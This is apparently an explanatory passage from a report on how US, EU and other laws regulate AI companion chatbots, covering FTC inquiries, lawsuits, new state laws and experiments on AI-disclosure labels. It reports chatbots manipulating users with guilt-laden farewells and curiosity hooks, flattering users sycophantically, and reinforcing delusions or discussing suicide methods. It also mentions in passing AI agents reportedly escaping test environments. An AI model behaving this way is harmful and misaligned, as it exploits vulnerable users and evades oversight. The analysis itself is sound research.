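The FTC has begun to collect some of this evidence. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It focused on children and teenagers, and used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The makers of Replika, Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie were not on the list, although De Freitas and colleagues had found that all four apps used manipulative farewells.

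The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* requires each company to explain how it makes money from its companions and whether it has found a connection between revenue and engagement. Companies must describe any feature likely to make chats longer or more frequent, whether or not they intended that result. They must also explain how they design characters, including any choices made to compete with other companies, and provide the system prompts for the 25 most popular characters in each age group.

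The order also requests the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of the minutes users spend each day. The 95th percentile could be particularly informative because the trials of chatbot dependence involved mostly light users. If the typical person spends ten minutes a day on an app and one in twenty spends five hours, an average would not show how much time the heaviest users spend, and they are the people most likely to have problems.

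The FTC has not yet published the results. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that such studies usually take about five years, but he expected this one "sometime next year". He said companies were cooperating and had begun sending data. Ferguson wants to understand the market before he brings cases, and plans to rely on established law against deception, unfairness and false advertising. Under his leadership, the agency's AI cases have mostly concerned deception. In one, it settled with Workado over allegedly false claims that the company's software could tell AI-written text from human writing. The agency has also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews.

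Ferguson hopes the study will show what consumers expect from chatbots, so that the FTC can judge whether companies' claims are false. This approach could lead to a case about a persona that promises confidentiality, but is less likely to lead to one about a curiosity hook, which may not be false. Fellow commissioner Mark Meador was more willing to act, writing when the study began that the agency "should not hesitate to act" if the facts showed violations.

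The FTC began a separate investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed it on 30 September. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, but the agency had not said which conduct it was examining. The investigation may have little to do with personas, since news coverage connected it to incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

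### The complaint and the fine against Replika

Outsiders can ask the FTC to investigate a company, and in January 2025 three organisations did so over Replika. Their complaint alleged that Replika's maker, Luka, used faked testimonials and manipulative sales tactics that took advantage of vulnerable users (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). The blurred picture was one of the complaint's examples. Such a complaint does not oblige the FTC to act.

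The testimonial allegation is the most conventional. If Luka invented satisfied customers, the FTC could treat that as ordinary false advertising without deciding anything about companionship. The design allegation would raise newer questions, because the FTC would have to decide when an offer of paid intimacy exploits someone's attachment rather than simply selling them something they want.

In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the company that makes Replika, €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Mills reports that the authority cited inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing users' data and a lack of transparency. None of these findings requires Luka to change how affectionate Replika is. Privacy law can still affect personas indirectly, because a companion that cannot lawfully store what a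 user confides in it will have less to build intimacy with.

### Europe's broader test

European consumer law may be better suited to regulating manipulative personas than American law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. It also bans misleading practices, and aggressive ones that use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without a threat of force.

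Under the directive, a regulator must show that a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, but need not prove substantial injury. The European Commission's 2021 guidance extends that term beyond purchases to decisions to continue using a service, such as scrolling further through a feed, so spending another ten minutes with a chatbot could count. The guidance does not bind courts, though, and a judge might take a narrower view.

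If a company can foresee that a practice will particularly affect people who are vulnerable because of their age, credulity or mental infirmity, the directive requires the practice to be assessed by its effect on the average member of that group. This test could apply to a companion app marketed to lonely people, though the directive does not list loneliness as a vulnerability.

The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. One is telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer doesn't buy. A chatbot that says it will disappear unless the user subscribes makes a similar appeal to pity, but a court might not apply the rule to it because a chatbot has no job to lose. Another is directly urging children to buy advertised products, which would cover a persona that told a child to upgrade.

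A persona that says "I exist solely for you" would face a different test in Europe. A regulator could use evidence that the line keeps people in the app, and would not have to show that the extra time harmed them. It would still have to show that the line misled people or put them under significant pressure, which a single wistful sentence might not do.

### Treating a persona as a defective product

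Families who believe a chatbot contributed to a death or serious injury have mostly used product liability law rather than consumer protection law. Product liability law makes companies responsible for harm caused by defective products, including those with defective designs. It suits these cases because the injury is grave and families don't need to prove that the company lied.

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on Character.AI personas, including one based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the app's humanlike design and lack of safeguards contributed to his death. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the claims.

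In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims that alleged harm from its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. The decision was preliminary, so it did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death.

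A persona is hard to classify as either design or expression. Giving a chatbot claimed feelings and a memory looks like a design choice, but users encounter those features as words. A court could treat a tendency to plead with users as a defect while treating any particular plea as protected expression. The case will not resolve this question, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Mills counts settlements in five lawsuits that month.

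OpenAI has faced similar cases over GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued the company in California. They alleged that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through memory, humanlike mannerisms and constant validation, and that the chatbot had discussed methods of suicide with their son. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some of them concerning adults who had developed delusions. By June 2026 AI companies faced at least 20 wrongful death cases, according to MLex.

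OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update may help some of these plaintiffs, since the company admitted releasing a flattering model despite its staff's concerns. It helps the Raines less because their son died on 11 April, two weeks before that update. Their case depends on earlier versions of GPT-4o, at least one of which was also sycophantic.

Causation will be difficult to prove in any of these cases. Suicide usually has several causes, and people already in distress are more likely to confide in a chatbot. Families can point to transcripts in which the chatbot said something dangerous, but it is much harder to prove that a month of flattery beforehand made the person more likely to act on it. The trials described earlier cannot settle this, because they excluded minors and were too small to measure rare, severe harm.

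### What social media cases add

Lawsuits over social media have tested the related argument that a company can be liable for how it keeps people's attention even if it is not liable for what they read. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. In the same month a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law.

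Companies have taken such claims seriously. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta later agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

Chatbot companies are in one way in a weaker position than Meta, because their own models write the replies. Social media companies can say that other users wrote the harmful posts, and a federal law often protects them on that basis. But free speech may be a stronger defence for a chatbot company, because much of a persona's influence comes through what it says, whereas an endless feed is plainly a design feature. A jury's finding about scrolling also does not establish whether warmth is addictive, and experimental trials so far suggest that warmth's average effect is modest.

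### The states' cases

State attorneys general can use consumer protection law without proving what caused a particular death. Several began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued and identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Kentucky filed its own lawsuit against the company and its two founders in January 2026. The state alleges that they marketed Character.AI as safe for young people while the app exposed minors to sexual content, psychological manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. It also alleges that some chatbots called themselves therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Bot Mutiny reports that the state wants $2,000 for each wilful violation, the company's profits from the alleged practices, and an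 order to stop them. The company's bankruptcy would not normally prevent a state from seeking such an order, though it can make money much harder to collect.

OpenAI now faces too many of these cases for a private settlement to end them all. Florida sued it in June 2026. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The lawsuits rely on state consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026) and seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Texas has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI,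 Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

As part of their case, the eight states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT's persona to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, that it has built strong protections for young people, and that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

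The states may find it easier to prove that OpenAI made misleading claims about safety than that an agreeable persona is unlawful, because a company's public statements are easy to document and safety clearly matters to customers. To prove that the persona itself is unlawful, the states would need evidence of how its agreeableness affected users. They could cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering replies made people surer they were right and more trusting of the model. OpenAI could cite Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic model moderated people's decisions. OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-4o, including the comparisons in which users returned more often to the flattering version, would probably be more useful to a court than either study.

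## What do the new laws on companion chatbots require?

Under general consumer protection law, a regulator has to prove that a persona misled or injured people. Since 2025, several US states have passed laws that avoid much of this difficulty by listing what a chatbot must tell its users and must not say to children. The law firm Baker Botts, in its note *Oregon SB 1546*, counts 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026.

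As of early December 2026, the main state laws in force deal with disclosure and suicide prevention. The rules on chatbots flattering users, claiming to have feelings or pleading with users to stay take effect on 1 January 2027 or later, and almost all of them protect only minors.

| Law | In force from | Notice that the chatbot is AI | Limits on the persona | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | At the start, then every three hours | None | Attorney general |
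| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | Sexual content, with known minors | Anyone injured |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | At the start, then every three hours, or every hour for minors | Claims to be human; manipulative techniques with minors | Attorney general and injured users |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for minors | Simulated dependence, guilt at goodbyes and engagement rewards, with minors | Anyone injured |
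| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | None of its own | Twelve "unsafe" features, with minors | Attorney general |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Repeated notices to children | Fourteen kinds of conduct, with children | Public prosecutors and harmed children |

All of these except Article 48 also require companies to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

### Does ChatGPT count as a companion?

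Every law in the table covers Replika. A law may also cover a general assistant, depending on how the state defines a companion, and these definitions differ a good deal.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike replies, can sustain a relationship over several conversations, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but ChatGPT has other uses too. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the definition probably covers some general chatbots, because a product can qualify without being designed for companionship. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, most people who had sought company or emotional support from AI had used general-purpose products, which supports this reading. Choosing ChatGPT's Friendly personality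 would make little difference to whether the law covers it. ChatGPT's memory matters more, because it helps sustain a relationship across conversations.

Oregon's definition is narrower. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained, humanlike relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. New York's Article 47 uses much the same three-part test. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT to help with tasks and that any companionship is incidental. A friendly preset would weaken that argument if it made the chatbot ask, unprompted, how the user was feeling about a break-up. A company that wanted to stay outside the law could train its assistant not to ask such questions, which would make the product less relationship-seeking.

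It is less clear whether Washington's law covers ChatGPT. The definition in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that passed the House, resembles California's but drops the requirement about social needs. The bill exempts voice assistants on stand-alone devices, such as smart speakers, if they do not form relationships with users. However, the law firm Hunton's summary of the enacted law, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, lists "general virtual assistants" among the exclusions. If that phrase refers to the same voice assistants, ChatGPT is probably covered.

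New York's new Article 48 is the clearest of these laws about which chatbots it covers. It applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes every general assistant, whatever its personality settings. A chatbot limited to customer service, research or technical help is exempt, but only if it cannot respond on other topics.

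### What already applies

The two state laws in the table that are already in force barely regulate a chatbot's persona. New York's Article 47 took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026) reproduces the wording, which does not prohibit the chatbot from declaring its love for the user between notices.

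California's SB 243 requires a notice that a companion chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. A company that clearly markets its app as AI may therefore not have to remind adults. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The company must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that SB 243, unlike the later Washington and Oregon laws, has no strong rules against manipulative ways of keeping people engaged.

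Utah has had a narrower law since May 2025. It covers mental health chatbots, requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts advertising in their conversations.

From July 2027, SB 243 will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Washington and Oregon require similar figures. These counts will be useful for suicide prevention, but they won't reveal much about dependence. None of the three laws requires companies to publish how long their heaviest users spend talking to chatbots, which the FTC has asked seven companies to disclose to it privately.

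### What a chatbot may not say to a child

Washington's governor signed the state's law on 24 March 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *Washington House Bill 2225*, 2026), and Oregon's governor signed that state's law a week later (Digital Policy Alert, *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*). Both laws address the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied.

Washington's law requires a company that knows a user is a minor, or aims its chatbot at minors, to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". The law defines these as techniques that make the chatbot engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. It lists eight examples, including simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account. Others are excessive praise designed to create attachment, prompting the user to come back for emotional support, and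 asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". If the user were a minor, the list would cover the AI companion that proposed upgrading to the pro version together.

Oregon also bars chatbots from showing distress or trying to arouse guilt or sympathy when a minor tries to leave, and from offering rewards or affirmations meant to maximise the time a minor spends with them. Companies must also prevent statements that would make a reasonable person believe they were talking to a human, "including" statements that simulate emotional dependence on the user. This wording leaves room for a company to argue that "I'm only an AI, but I can't manage without you" is allowed, since nobody would take the speaker for a human. The ban on arousing guilt or sympathy would still apply if the chatbot said this in reply to a minor's goodbye.

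Colorado takes a similar approach in a law that takes effect on the same day (Fox and Shah, 2026, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*). According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, companies may not give known minors points or rewards to encourage engagement. They must also take technically feasible measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence.

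Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Article 48 on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits twelve features for minors, several of which go well beyond manipulation. A chatbot may not suggest that it experiences human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, or produce anything "framed as" its personal opinions, even when the user asks for one. It also may not engage in "flattery or sycophancy", which the law does not define, or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The attorney general can by regulation prohibit other features that simulate companionship.

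Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Praise is allowed unless it is excessive and "disproportionate to the context".

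The examples below show how these laws differ. In each one, a chatbot sends a message to a user known to be 15. The first three messages are replies to a goodbye, and the last starts a conversation the next day. The verdicts are interpretations of the laws' wording, and courts or regulators may interpret it differently.

| Message | Washington | Oregon | New York, Article 48 | California, SB 1119 |
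|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't go, I get so lonely at night" | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you" | Arguable | Probably allowed | Arguable | Arguable |
| "Sleep well, I enjoyed hearing about your sister" | Allowed | Allowed | Barred, as a claimed emotion | Arguable |
| "How did the interview go? You seemed nervous" | Allowed | Allowed | Barred, as a use of personal information from an earlier session | Depends on whether a parent has turned on memory |

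All four laws cover the chatbot's plea to stay, but none clearly covers the curiosity hook, a promise of interesting news that kept people in the farewell experiments chatting far longer than any plea did. Washington and California restrict statements that discourage breaks, and a regulator could try to apply those clauses to the hook. Oregon's clause is about distress, guilt and sympathy, which the hook doesn't involve. The legislators seem to have listed the tactics that people find most objectionable, which are not the most effective ones.

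New York's rules are the only ones that clearly bar the pleasantry about the sister, but they could also prevent some useful help. Article 48 bans the use of information about a minor's health or personal affairs that the chatbot learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session, and it states no exception for safety. Read literally, this would stop a chatbot from remembering a teenager's peanut allergy when suggesting a recipe, or from being more careful with someone who mentioned self-harm the week before. California's rule on memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

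Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes two opposite reactions to Article 48. Jim Steyer, head of the watchdog group Common Sense Media, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Justine Gluck, of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, warned that several of its categories are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". The law's strength and vagueness may be related, since a ban on flattery that defined the word carefully would be easier for companies to obey but also easier to work around.

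### Time limits, memory and age checks

California regulates children's account settings as well as what chatbots say. From July 2027, a child's account must by default turn off memory and push notifications and limit chats to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit would seldom affect people who use a chatbot as little as the trial participants did, but the average Character.AI user reportedly spent two hours a day on it.

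A company must either determine each user's age or apply these child protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong explain that phones and app stores will pass on an age bracket that users enter when setting up an account. On the web, companies must meet the standard of a 2024 social media law. Its proposed regulations would accept methods such as facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement of their age. A company could avoid such checks by offering everyone the same cautious persona, so a law about children might also make the default persona less affectionate for adults.

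New York's Article 48 has a similar effect. A company can use the prohibited features only with people whose age it has checked by an approved method and whom it does not know to be minors. A company that doesn't check ages must remove those features for everyone in the state.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but the replacements do not begin until 1 July. For those six months, California law would not specifically require a chatbot to remind a known minor to take a break, although the general disclosure and crisis rules would continue.

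Under the final text of California's rules, a company facing a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either alert a parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If it knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. An early account, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), made the rules sound stricter by reporting that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

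SB 1119 defines a dark pattern as a design choice that has "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy", whether or not that effect is intended. But the law prohibits dark patterns only in the interface for the safety features it requires. For example, a company may not hide a parental control behind confusing menus. The law uses a separate list of fourteen kinds of conduct to determine whether the persona's conversation is manipulative.

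### What someone suing would have to prove

The new laws remove the hardest part of a consumer protection case, proving that a persona caused substantial injury. In New York, the attorney general would need to show that a company provided a chatbot with a prohibited feature to someone in the state. The case would also depend on whether the company knew the user was a minor or had failed to check. The state would not have to prove that anyone intended the behaviour or that the child came to harm. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court could order a company to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

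In Washington, Oregon and California, most of the persona rules require only "reasonable measures" to prevent the conduct, so one clingy reply among millions would not prove a violation. A regulator would need evidence that the company had tested too little or had ignored a known pattern. An audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues would be a good start, because a company would struggle to call its measures reasonable if its chatbot pleaded with simulated teenagers in a third of farewells.

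Some clauses also require evidence of purpose. Washington's rule on praise applies only to praise "designed to" foster attachment or prolong use, and Oregon's rule on rewards has a similar condition. Purpose could be hard to prove when a model has learned flattery from users' ratings and nobody at the company asked for it. A state might argue that choosing a model because users return to it more often is enough, but neither law specifies whether it is.

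Private lawsuits could matter as much as official ones. Baker Botts calls Oregon's right to sue the "structural shift", because each violation can cost a company $1,000 even if the user's actual losses are smaller. California's SB 243 already allowed the same sum, but it contained few rules about persona that users could sue over. In both states, the user must have suffered some injury. Washington treats a violation as a breach of its general consumer protection act, which lets people sue for injury to their business or property. A teenager who spent money on virtual gifts to placate a companion might therefore be able to sue, but might not if the only harm was emotional.

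SB 1119 lets a child sue for actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, without proving that the child was harmed.

California also requires independent audits, starting by 2029, but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million until 2032. OpenAI, Google and Meta exceed that threshold, but many companion app makers probably don't, so the products with the most intense personas may go unaudited the longest.

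### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act protects adults. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" in certain circumstances. It covers both general assistants and companion apps because it has no definition of a companion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

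A regulator would have to prove that the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It would also have to prove that the technique leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The farewell experiments would help prove the first parts but not the last, since an extra half-minute is not significant harm.

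Article 5 also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if the other conditions are met. Loneliness is not on the list, though a lawyer might argue that severe isolation counts as a social situation.

Article 50 requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The delays to the Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 covered Article 50's requirement to mark AI-generated content, but not this duty. Article 50 probably changes little for a product that introduces itself as an AI companion.

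The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, aimed partly at dark patterns and addictive design, and scheduled the proposal for late 2026. The act would bind companies only after the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on it.

China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in draft measures on humanlike interactive AI services, published in December 2025. Under the draft, companies could not design services with the goal of replacing users' social lives or making users dependent. A service would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, offer an easy way out, and stop promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing certain words. This last rule would prevent the curiosity hook, since a chatbot could not respond to "goodbye" by announcing that it has one more thing to say. It would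 also protect adults. The draft is part of a system in which the state controls what chatbots may say about politics, but a rule about ending a conversation does not depend on that system.

British and Australian rules focus on harmful content and would not prohibit a companion chatbot from merely acting needy. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies mainly to search engines and services where users share material with one another, so it can cover Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to use, but may not cover a chatbot that talks privately to one person. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companies to keep companion chatbots from exposing children to sexual or self-harm material.

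### Could Washington override the states?

In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. But in late October 2026, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and the states have continued to regulate without it.

The federal government could also try to override, or pre-empt, the state laws. Congress can do this by passing a statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws RAISE the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that such an order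 does not have the pre-emptive weight of an act of Congress. A state chatbot law remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

The order called for a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave child safety protections alone. This may be another reason legislators have written their persona rules for minors. A state ban on manipulative farewells for adults would be harder to defend politically, even though the experimental evidence is about adults.

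The task force is expected to argue that state laws burden interstate commerce and violate the First Amendment. New York's Article 48 has some protection against the commerce argument because it does not apply to users who are physically outside the state. The First Amendment argument is a more serious threat.

### The free speech objection

Companies can argue that a rule about what a persona may say is a rule about speech. American courts usually uphold a law that singles out speech for its content only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. New York's ban on personal opinions looks particularly vulnerable. If a 17-year-old asked a chatbot which of two poems it preferred, the chatbot could not lawfully frame its answer as an opinion, though any newspaper could print one. Users have an interest too, because the First Amendment protects the right to receive speech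 as well as to produce it.

The most relevant precedent may be *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The court did not accept that games were different because players took part in the story. It also rejected the state's research, which showed a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not prove that one caused the other. The evidence on chatbots and teenagers has much the same weakness, since it consists largely of self-reports.

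States can reply that they are regulating a product's design, and that no one is trying to express an idea when a chatbot claims to be lonely. In the *Garcia* case, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but the case was a lawsuit over a death and did not test any of these laws. States can also argue that false claims made to keep a customer are misleading commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument is stronger when a persona asks for money to save the relationship than when it expresses ordinary affection in a conversation where nothing is for sale.

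Courts have recently been more willing to accept online protections for children. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. But that law concerned material that states may already keep from minors, which does not include a chatbot's friendliness. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds in place for the time being, but blocked a provision on displaying like counts, which the judges treated as a restriction on content.

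These decisions suggest that courts will probably uphold some parts of the laws and strike down others. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot is software, more readily than bans on speech. Time limits apply whatever the chatbot says, although they still restrict how much a child can hear. Oregon's rule against using guilt to keep a child from leaving a conversation is narrow, and a court could see it as protecting the child's decision to leave. New York's bans on opinions and flattery cover much more harmless conversation, so they will be harder to defend.

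The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* lists both industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as opponents of an early version of the bill. OpenAI, however, supported another bill, SB 1119, Lecher reports. The New York Assembly passed its bill unanimously, though its sponsor there, Alex Bores, described significant opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. If a court strikes down some of New York's twelve prohibitions, a severability clause is meant to keep the others in force.

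## Does telling users that they are talking to a machine protect them?

Most of the new chatbot laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, and some require repeated reminders. The theory is that people who remember that a companion is software will discount its affection and depend on it less. A notice clearly helps anyone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person. But in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria, one of the researchers behind the taxonomy of chatbot dark patterns, says that very few people make this mistake, and that knowing they are talking to AI does not change how their brains respond. Karpas compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose owners looked after a digital creature they knew wasn't alive.

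### Labels and persuasion

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether an AI label makes a chatbot less persuasive. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to win their support with facts and to hide that aim. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no disclosure, an AI label, or the same label with an explanation of the chatbot's aim. The label appeared on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout. The card with the explanation named the policy the chatbot would promote and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

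| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, with the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also didn't noticeably change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. People who were shown the label noticed it, since 98% recalled it afterwards, though 30% of those who weren't shown one also remembered seeing one. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

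Labels can fail even when they inform people, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about a policy. Of those who saw an AI label, 95% believed an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. Yet the message changed the views of people who saw the AI label about as much as it changed everyone else's. The label credited an "expert AI model", which may have made up for any distrust.

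Some earlier studies did find that an AI label counts against an argument. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. However, people can rate an argument poorly and still shift their views towards its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues measured that shift directly.

Explaining the chatbot's aim worked much better than the label alone, cutting persuasion roughly in half. People who saw the explanation thought of more counterarguments and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, though they were no angrier. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The experiment can't show which part of the explanation mattered, and learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose may have been especially off-putting. It also covered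 only one conversation, and people might stop reading the explanation by the tenth time they saw it.

### Labels and closeness

Labeling a persona as an AI could weaken a user's bond with it even if the label doesn't change political opinions. The best evidence that a label can weaken a bond comes from *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). German university students spent 15 minutes exchanging increasingly personal answers with a partner, a standard method for making strangers feel close. The partner's answers came either from real people or from a language model playing fictional students. The researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true.

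Among the 334 students in this comparison, those who believed they had an AI partner rated their closeness at 3.72 on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation below the 4.17 average of those who believed they had a human one. The AI group also wrote replies about 8% shorter. But its closeness ratings still rose by 1.03 points during the exchange, compared with 1.21 for the other group. The AI label therefore removed only a small part of the effect, even though the supposed AI gave itself a name, an age, a home town and a degree subject.

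Labels have similarly modest effects on how caring a reply seems. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice as 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when they thought it came from an AI rather than a human. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* reports that readers felt more empathy for human-written stories than for AI-written ones, and that naming the author widened the gap from 0.24 to 0.60 standard deviations. However, when ChatGPT had based its story on the reader's own experience, readers who knew that ChatGPT wrote it felt about as much empathy for it as for a human's story. Companion apps similarly tailor their replies to the user, so a label may affect those replies less than generic text.

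These experiments mostly compare people who believe they are talking to a human with people who believe they are talking to an AI. Someone who opens Replika already believes they are talking to an AI, so a reminder cannot make them feel less close to it by correcting a false belief.

### Could reminders do harm?

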